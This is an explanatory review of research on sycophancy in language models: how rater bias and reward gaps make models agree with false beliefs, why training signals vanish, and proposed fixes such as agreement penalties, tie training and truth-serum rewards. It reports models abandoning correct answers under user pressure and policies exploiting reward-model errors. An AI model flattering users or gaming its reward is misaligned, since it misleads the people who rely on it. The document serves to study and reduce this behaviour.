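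For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred less agreement. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the overall margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the claim, the user and the instructions to raters, and is not simply a liking for agreement. They add that a dataset full of true claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward even if every rater judged correctly.

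Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In the same study, the researchers looked for values that could lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value, and used them to train Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised these values. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the study shows that a well-meant instruction can increase sycophancy, but not that most do.

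### How a reward gap changes the model

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when a developer optimises a model against a reward that favours agreement. Take a prompt that conveys a false belief, and let a(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The RLHF optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight w = e^(r/β) and divides by the average weight, Z. (With their inverse β, Shapira and colleagues write w as e^(βr).)

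The new agreement rate is therefore the starting model's average of a·w divided by its average of w. Subtracting the old rate, the average of a, gives their covariance theorem:

change in agreement rate = Cov(a, w) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have above-average weight among the answers the starting model would give.

Since every answer here either agrees or corrects, the theorem also has a simpler form. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the starting model's answers that agree and correct, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights in the two groups. Then

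change in agreement rate = p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p₁p₀ peaks at 0.25, when the model agrees half the time, and is close to zero when it almost always does one or the other. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively protected. That is true only if optimisation is mild, as a rearrangement of the formula makes clear:

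odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁ / m₀

Suppose the starting model agrees 1% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. At β = 1, the ratio m₁/m₀ is 2.7 and the optimal policy agrees only 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 and the optimal policy agrees 99.6% of the time. A low starting rate therefore does not guarantee safety, although training may stop far short of the optimum.

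If all the answers have the same learned reward, m₁ equals m₀, so a model that endorsed 70% of false beliefs before training would still endorse 70% afterwards. A reward that favours agreement makes the model more sycophantic.

### When a few high-scoring answers decide the outcome

When β is large, optimisation is weak and w is approximately 1 + r/β. The formula then reduces to

change in agreement rate ≈ p₁ p₀ × reward gap / β

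where the reward gap is the mean learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. A positive gap raises sycophancy and a negative gap lowers it.

Under stronger optimisation, mean reward can mislead because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which agreement has the higher mean reward but a few excellent corrections outweigh it. The reverse can also happen, and is more worrying. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth are charming enough to score 5. The mean reward is 0.5 for agreement and 1 for corrections, a gap of −0.5. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, the optimal policy agrees 49% of the time at β = 5 but 85% at β = 1, where optimisation is stronger. A developer who had checked only the mean gap would have expected training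 to reduce sycophancy.

The same concern applies to best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, and let a be 1 if that answer agrees and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues prove that selection changes the agreement rate by N × Cov(a, U^(N−1)). As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on whether agreement or correction is more common among those answers.

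### From raters' choices to the reward gap

With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the learned reward gap between two answers settles at log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of raters who prefer the first. The calculation is the same as for DPO, with the reward gap in place of z.

Shapira and colleagues' mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of this log-odds over mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the statistic equals the reward gap. For example, if 60% of raters preferred agreement on every mixed pair, the gap would be 0.41.

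The gap can be negative even when most votes favour agreement, because log-odds give lopsided comparisons extra influence. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each get 60% of the vote against a correction, and the rest are so absurd that they get 1%. Agreement then wins about 54% of all votes, but the mean log-odds is −0.09 and the reward model favours corrections on average. Blatantly bad sycophantic answers can therefore hide a preference for subtler ones.

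Real preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model only approximately. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still at least

bias statistic − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' split on mixed pairs, and both the true and the predicted splits stay between δ and 1 − δ. With an error of two percentage points and splits between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is 0.22. The 60% majority would still guarantee a positive gap, but a 55% majority, with a statistic of 0.20, would not. They also give an example with four possible answers in which the statistic is 0.316 and the gap is −0.066, so a large enough misfit can reverse the sign.

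### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using question-answering prompts from Sharma and colleagues' SycophancyEval test set. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, Shapira's team generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

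The reward gap was positive, favouring the sycophantic answer, on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. The reward favoured accuracy on most prompts, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

There are two reasons to treat the exact share with caution. First, the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. A reward model that rewards confident, encouraging prose could score the agreeing answers higher for that reason alone. Second, not every prompt contained a false belief. In one template, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of the published sample prompts is a question about the model's favourite colour.

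They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers, so some agreement was likely. But the result shows that a gap measured on deliberately contrasting answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

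Shapira and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and the second was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but one pair of models is not enough to show that a reward gap was the cause.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If biased data cannot be replaced, a developer can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents training from increasing sycophancy:

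corrected reward = r − λ, for agreeing answers to prompts that convey a false belief

λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀))

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−λ/β). This value of λ brings their average weight down to m₀, so the odds of agreement stay at their starting value. If every agreeing answer scored one point above every correction, λ would be 1. In the example with the few charming answers, λ is about 1.76 at β = 1, even though the mean gap is negative.

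Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty does not change how the policy ranks corrections, so whatever else the reward model has learned about good corrections still applies.

It also doesn't reduce the sycophancy a model already has. A larger λ would, but the policy would then no longer be the closest one to the RLHF optimum.

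Estimating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of resources, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. The practical version therefore uses a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs, chosen so that agreement does not rise on average, though it may still rise on some of them.

Any version of the penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to recognise when the user's belief is false. Otherwise, it would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Detection is hard because an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating it. Reinforcement learning may then find answers that score highly with the reward model but go undetected.

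Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. As evidence that the general approach works, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted an agreement score from the reward, using a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations) to compute the score. They report that this reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Selection only chooses among answers the model would have written anyway, so it tests the probe less severely than reinforcement learning would.

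### Separating those who ask from those who rate

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the beliefs the prompt expresses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that using raters who did not write the prompts would produce less sycophantic rewards, but they have not tested this.

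The comparison of three datasets offers weak support. Chatbot Arena users generally vote on answers to their own prompts, and that dataset had by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But on contested factual claims, the margin was larger in HH-RLHF, at 9.8 points compared with 7.8 in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, so a proper test would need to give the same pairs to both kinds of rater.

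Separate raters would not help with misconceptions that most people share. If 60% of the public believed that antibiotics cure colds, independent raters recruited from the public would probably still favour answer B. Raters with relevant expertise or access to references would address this more directly, and Sharma and colleagues argue for methods that go beyond unaided non-expert judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking a dataset separately for valid and invalid user claims and reweighting it before training, so that the preference for agreement is not concentrated where users need correcting.

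### Training on deliberate ties

An even split in the labels removes the signal when one answer is better, but it can be useful when the answers are equally good. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant feature and chooses the winner at random. The balanced labels then work against any preference between the two answers that the policy develops during training.

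The method addresses a problem that correct labels do not solve. In a simplified linear model, Moya and colleagues prove that DPO generally learns to rely on an irrelevant feature if the chosen answers have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with something that does matter. Agreement with the user could be such a feature, because users are often right and good answers then agree with them. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the correlation is a property of the data and not a sampling error.

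Ties weaken this reliance. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, the fraction of the reliance that remains is at most

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here λ₀ measures how much the answers differ in irrelevant features in the ordinary pairs, and σ² measures the same thing in the ties. The formula assumes the differences are equally large for every irrelevant feature. If ties make up a quarter of the data and σ² is five times λ₀, at most 37.5% of the reliance on these features remains.

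Moya and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better choice, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were irrelevant but correlated with quality in the training data. When they reversed that correlation in the test data, accuracy was 64.2% after ordinary DPO and 86.7% after DPO with ties. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92%.

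In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie changes the model more during training when the model's implicit rewards for the two answers are further apart. They train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs, pick the ties on which its implicit rewards differ most, and then train again from the beginning with those ties included. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random.

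Random labels reduce a bias without eliminating it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every style-only pair against the style that the ordinary pairs favour. It weights these pairs so that the average difference in style across the whole dataset is zero at the start of training. The paper does not compare the two labelling schemes in an experiment. Unlike random labels, reversed labels require the developer to know which style the data favours.

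None of these experiments measured sycophancy. A suitable tie might pair two equally helpful answers to a question of taste, one that shares the user's opinion and one that does not. The two antibiotics answers would be a bad choice, because random labels on them would train the model to treat accuracy as irrelevant. Tie training also works relative to the reference model, so it can stop DPO from adding to a preference for agreement but does not reduce one that the starting model already has.

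Tie training also depends on the judgment of whoever decides that two answers are equally good. A commenter on the blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* raised the case of a judge who can tell only whether an answer looks good after careful inspection. The reply was that tie training could not take a model beyond that standard, though it could reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance. Raters who shared the user's belief about antibiotics might judge a correction of that belief and an endorsement of it equally good, and their ties would then weaken what the model had learned from accurate labels.

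## Equal rewards in reinforcement learning

A preference pair contains an accurate answer even if the model would never have written one, but in reinforcement learning the model usually learns only from answers it writes itself. The training signal can therefore disappear either because accurate and harmful answers receive the same reward, or because the model gives the harmful answer so consistently that training has no other answer to compare it with.

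### Why a model that almost always agrees learns slowly

Policy-gradient methods are the standard way to do reinforcement learning on language models. At each step, the model samples an answer, a reward function scores it, and training changes the parameters by the score times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected reward.

Suppose the model can give only two answers to the antibiotics prompt, and a single logit sets p, the probability of the harmful one. The gradient of the harmful answer's log-probability with respect to this logit is 1 − p, and the accurate answer's is −p. The model samples the two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average gradient on the logit is

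p(1 − p) × r_harmful − (1 − p)p × r_accurate = p(1 − p) × (r_harmful − r_accurate)

If the two answers have equal rewards, the gradient is zero for any p. It also approaches zero as p approaches 1, even if the accurate answer has a clearly higher reward. For example, if the harmful answer's reward is one point lower, the gradient is −0.25 at p = 0.5 but only −0.0099 at p = 0.99.

DPO does not have this factor, because the developer supplies both answers. In the same model, the accurate answer's log-probability gradient minus the harmful one's is −p − (1 − p) = −1, so DPO changes the logit by −βσ(−z) times the learning rate. At the first step, this change is −β/2 times the learning rate for every p.

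| Probability of the harmful answer | Policy gradient, reward difference of −1 | DPO's first step, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | −0.0099 | −0.05 |
| 0.999 | −0.0010 | −0.05 |

Developers choose a separate learning rate for each method, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. A policy-gradient run that starts at 99.9% agreement needs about nine times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts at 99%. A DPO run at β = 0.1 needs about 1.6 times as many.

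When a model is nearly certain of its answer, the optimal policy is still right, but training may take very long to reach it. For example, if the model starts at 99% agreement and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees only about 0.5% of the time.

### Low reward variance means a small gradient

Real models have far more than two answers, and Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of the result. For any one prompt,

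length of the gradient of expected reward ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

The standard deviation is over the model's own answers to the prompt, L is the answer length in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. The gradient is therefore small whenever the model's likely answers all score about the same, even if much better answers exist. The same holds for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, at the start of each iteration.

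Earlier research showed that gradients vanish when a policy is nearly deterministic. Razin, Zhou and colleagues consider near-determinism unlikely in language models, which can word an answer in many ways. But a model that can express agreement in a hundred ways still has almost no reward variance if they all get the same score. Razin, Zhou and colleagues give trying to reverse an existing behaviour as a typical case of low reward variance, and training against sycophancy fits that description well.

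"Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models" reports tests of two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of these, the model's answers to many prompts all received nearly the same low reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. Raising the learning rate, making sampling more random and rewarding varied outputs did not solve the problem. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked better, because its gradient need not vanish when the model's own answers are all bad. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

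### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this bound in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* to show that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3). They measure the variance on the starting model and average it over the training prompts.

Both results are worst-case guarantees and can be far from the actual speed. A thousandfold drop in variance guarantees only a tenfold increase in training time. In the two-answer model at p = 0.99, the earlier bound allows a gradient of about 1.3, but the actual gradient is 0.0099.

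The benchmarks developers use to choose reward models usually report accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. This is a weakness because a model can rank every pair correctly while giving all likely answers nearly the same score. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

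In their main experiment, they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its rankings, varying how many of the training answers came from the policy. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but gave answers scores that were close together. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used each one to train Pythia-2.8B for six passes through the data, with three runs per reward.

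| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfectly accurate, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models raised it more than ArmoRM, the model that defined the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and overall accuracy.

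These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to demonstrate the point. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall, because the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors.

A developer who wants to avoid sycophancy should therefore check the size of the gap between the scores for corrections and agreement, as well as its sign. If a reward model always scores corrections slightly higher but tone affects its scores much more, most of the variance comes from tone, and the policy will mainly learn tone. If the reward model scores agreement higher, high variance makes the policy sycophantic sooner.

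### How GRPO compares answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the most common method for training models to reason. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a reward function scores them. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers to the antibiotics prompt correct the user and score 1, while the other six agree and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correction gets an advantage of +1.73 and each agreement gets −0.58.

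If all eight answers get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero. GRPO then sets the advantages to zero, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. *ExTra* (2026) points out that only the KL penalty is left, if the developer uses one.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, the GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers. With very large groups, this changes the two-answer model's factor from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore helps with rare answers, but small groups often contain none. In a group of eight, all the answers are harmful 92% of the time when p = 0.99, and the average update is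 about 0.026, compared with 0.46 at p = 0.5.

Groups in which every answer earns the same reward are common. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64 would contain only right or only wrong answers. For 11.2% of the problems, the model's 64 recorded attempts were either all right or all wrong, so larger groups would probably help little on those problems.

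A learned reward rarely gives exactly equal scores, but nearly equal scores cause a different problem. If eight agreeing answers score between 0.900 and 0.902, GRPO gives them advantages as large as if their scores were spread in the same pattern between 0 and 1. It then trains at full strength on whatever caused the tiny differences, which may be wording or noise.

### Dropping or reusing groups with identical rewards

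*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding it to a version of GRPO that already had several other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

Discarding prompts wastes the answers the model has already written. If a developer keeps sampling on the same prompt instead, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one answer of each kind takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers in total, on average. That is 3 answers at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.99.

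*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling mainly strengthens the penalty on wrong answers and does little to reinforce the rare correct ones. This is because a rare correct answer nearly always appears in a mixed group, which GRPO would have used anyway.

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning from groups of answers that all receive the same reward. Its method, RL-ZVP, gives every answer in a group a positive advantage if all are right and a negative one if all are wrong. The size of the advantage at each token depends on how uncertain the model was there. Such groups made up 30% to 99% of each batch in the paper's runs, so GRPO had left much of the data unused.

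On six mathematics benchmarks, RL-ZVP raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base to 55.1%, compared with 49.9% for GRPO. Dynamic sampling reached 49.6% despite generating more than five times as many answers. However, *Beyond Entropy* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) found that RL-ZVP did slightly worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving 60.7% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 62.5% for GRPO and 63.8% for DAPO. That average included tests of science and general knowledge, where RL-ZVP fell furthest behind, so its advantage may not extend beyond mathematics.

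Xu and colleagues' own method, CPO, computes each token's probability with and without a reference answer in the prompt, and rewards the tokens that the reference makes more likely. This works even when all the answers have the same reward. CPO reached 70.2% in the same comparison.

### Starting from a rare mistake

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) train a model on problems it almost always solves. They take one of its rare wrong answers, cut it off partway, and have the model continue from there. They choose the cut so that the model recovers about half the time, the success rate at which rewards of 0 and 1 vary most.

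Researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 128 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems and selected the 2,147 that it got wrong between one and seven times. Ordinary training on these problems raised average accuracy on five benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training the model to continue from the openings of its failed attempts raised accuracy to 44.5%, about the same as training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty (44.0%). Training from failed openings made the model better at recovering from bad reasoning but slightly less likely to follow good reasoning it had been given.

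Starting a mostly accurate model from the opening of a rare answer that gives in to the user could make it more robust to pressure. A model that almost always agrees would instead need to start from the opening of a rare correction. Kim and colleagues did not test either use.

### When every answer is wrong but well rewarded

All of these methods assume the reward is correct. In mathematics, a program can usually check the answer, but a learned reward may give the highest score to eight answers that all agree with a false belief. The table compares what each method would do in that case with what it would do if the reward correctly gave all eight a low score.

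| Method | All eight agree and score low | All eight agree and score high |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No update | No update |
| Dynamic sampling | Skips the prompt | Skips the prompt |
| RL-ZVP | Makes agreement less likely | Makes agreement more likely |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | Does not apply, since the model rarely succeeds | Can train the model to abandon rare corrections |
| CPO with an accurate reference | Favours tokens that fit the reference | Favours tokens that fit the reference |
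| Supervised fine-tuning on corrections | Makes corrections more likely | Makes corrections more likely |

Only the last two help in the right-hand column, because they bring in information from outside the reward. Even then, the benefit may not last, because once the model starts to write corrections, its groups contain both kinds of answer, and a reward that favours agreement will train the corrections away. CPO does not prevent this, since it never reverses the direction set by the reward in a mixed group. A developer who has reliable reference answers would probably do better to use them to fix the reward.

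RL-ZVP is the riskiest choice with a biased reward, because it trains the model towards agreement where equal rewards would otherwise give no signal and do no harm. Le and colleagues tested it only on tasks with checkable answers and left ambiguous feedback as an open problem.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, try to give truthful answers a higher reward without any labels. They use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the economist Dražen Prelec designed for surveys whose correct answers nobody can check. Each sample in a GRPO group answers a true-or-false question and also predicts how often the group will answer "true". Its reward has two parts:

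information score = log(actual share giving this answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

prediction score = −KL(actual shares ‖ this sample's predicted shares)

The information score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and the prediction score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the user says that antibiotics cure colds, 70% of samples answer "true", and every sample predicted that 80% would. The information score is log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 for "true" and log(0.3/0.2) = +0.41 for "false", so the correction scores higher even though fewer samples gave it. The method depends on good predictions, because agreeing with the user would have scored higher if every sample had predicted 60%.

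The theory assumes that the samples behave like survey respondents who share the same background beliefs, each with a private opinion drawn from what the model believes. It also assumes that a sample's own opinion changes what it should expect the others to say. Finally, it assumes that each sample has a fixed probability λ, the sycophancy rate, of ignoring its opinion and repeating the user's view, and otherwise answers honestly.

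Under these assumptions, the main theorem applies to a partly sycophantic group (0 < λ < 1) whose samples make the best possible predictions. As the group grows, the expected reward becomes positive for honest answers and negative for sycophantic ones. A further theorem shows that samples cannot earn a higher information score by all adopting another answering rule.

The theorem holds only on average over questions, so agreement can still earn more on a particular one, and it gives no guarantee for the groups of 64 used in the experiments. Mytsyk and colleagues also do not prove that GRPO training lowers λ. If every sample repeats the user's view and confidently predicts that the others will too, all the rewards are zero and the gradient disappears. The method can therefore strengthen honest answers only if the model already gives them sometimes.

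### What the truth serum achieved

The main experiment trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the opinion was present fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by two points. With a version of GRPO that rewarded correct answers directly, 5% of answers changed, so on this model the label-free reward did about as well as one that used labels.

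The results on other models were weaker. On the same test, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B showed no clear improvement, though Qwen started at only 10%. Phi-3-mini improved, but its training collapsed onto a single response, and the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose a checkpoint by hand. On a second test, where the user keeps pushing back over five turns, all five models held their position longer on average, and the gain was statistically significant for three.

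It is also unclear why the method works. Training on the information score alone made SmolLM3 more sycophantic, as the theory predicts when nothing keeps the predictions accurate. But training on the prediction score alone reduced the share of changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward, even though a sample's own answer affects that score only through the group's totals. Mytsyk and colleagues cannot explain this, but they suggest, among other possibilities, that the prompt itself discourages agreement because it tells the model that surprisingly common answers earn a reward.

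They also tried related scoring rules. Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for matching another sample when the answer is rare, cut the share of changed answers by 15 points, while Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which has a stronger guarantee for small groups, raised it by 11 points. They conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers matters most, but the robust version's scores are noisier, which could also explain its failure. They trained each configuration only once.

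Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples with correct labels did slightly better, with 1% of answers still changing, and used about one-eightieth of the compute. The truth serum is therefore most useful where labels are scarce. But it rewards what the model believes, so a model that believed antibiotics cure colds would learn to say so more consistently.

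## What experiments show about training sycophancy away

Preference training often leaves a model sycophantic and sometimes makes it more so, but vanishing gradients are rarely the best explanation. In the best-documented case, the training signal was strong but favoured agreement. When researchers trained directly on pairs that contrasted an accurate answer with an agreeable one, sycophancy usually fell. Only one of the studies below published margins, and its loss became almost flat in both a successful run and a failed one. In the other studies, any link to vanishing gradients is an inference.

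### How DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic

The developers of OLMo 3 publish its training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training, so other researchers can see at which stage a behaviour appears. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a team from Stanford and Columbia took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

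The team also replaced DPO with other methods, using the same data.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Correct answers abandoned | Replies with no readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 2% |
| More supervised fine-tuning, on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0% |
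| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

APO-Zero and APO-Down are two versions of anchored preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. The figures for IPO and APO-Down are the least reliable, because so many replies contained no readable answer. Even without those figures, lost gradient is a poor fit for the pattern. KTO's gradient almost disappears on bad answers with a high implied reward, while SimPO has no reference margin that could make its loss small too early. Methods that lose their signal in such different ways would probably not all have failed in the same way.

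The increase depends on the kind of challenge. In six further challenges, the user named a particular wrong option, as in the antibiotics example. OLMo 3 gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. DPO had almost no room to make this behaviour worse, but it did not correct it either.

### Learning the difference between two teachers

OLMo 3's DPO dataset contains about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This recipe follows the delta-learning hypothesis (Geng and colleagues, 2025) that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if the better one is not especially good. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. The rest are longer conversations.

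Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate of abandoned answers to 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The researchers trace this to the teachers, the models that wrote the answers. Let p_C(y) be the probability that the chosen teacher writes answer y, and p_R(y) the probability that the rejected teacher does. If a pair contains one answer from each, the probability that A is the chosen teacher's answer is

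p_C(A) p_R(B) / (p_C(A) p_R(B) + p_R(A) p_C(B)) = σ(log(p_C(A)/p_R(A)) − log(p_C(B)/p_R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), which is high for anything the chosen teacher writes more often than the rejected one, whether or not the developer wanted it. In the challenge test, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The log of the ratio between these rates is about 3.1, so the labels implicitly favour giving way. But the training prompts rarely contain a challenge, so the student has to learn this behaviour from the teachers' ordinary answers.

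Several results support the explanation. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B wrote every chosen answer, the trained model abandoned only 0.6% of its correct answers. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The OLMo 2 models help separate sycophancy from size, because the smaller teacher is more sycophantic than the larger one. A student trained to prefer the smaller teacher's answers had a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for a student trained to prefer the larger teacher's answers.

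But the teachers' rates explain only part of the result. A student trained to prefer Qwen3-14B's responses to Qwen3-4B's reached 24.5%, nearly double the starting rate, although Qwen3-14B abandons slightly fewer answers than Qwen3-4B.

It is also unclear what Qwen3-0.6B's low rate means. When the user named a wrong option, it gave in 59.1% of the time, more often than Qwen3-32B at 54.0%. Perhaps it repeats its previous answer unless the user supplies another. Training against such a teacher could make a student more likely to reconsider its answers, which is not quite the same as making it more sycophantic. In any case, swapping the labels is not a remedy, since it cut the student's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many of its replies contained no readable answer.

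Results for Tülu 3 8B, another open model, also suggest that the cause is the data rather than DPO itself. With its original preference data, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, it rose to 27.0%.

### Why filtering the data hardly helped

The researchers found no small group of bad pairs that a developer could remove to prevent the increase. Only 11 conversations in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in to a false correction.

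A judge model then scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view. Among both chosen and rejected answers, about 6% in each group endorsed it. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. So the labels were mostly right about explicit false beliefs, and the pairs do not show the direct preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe.

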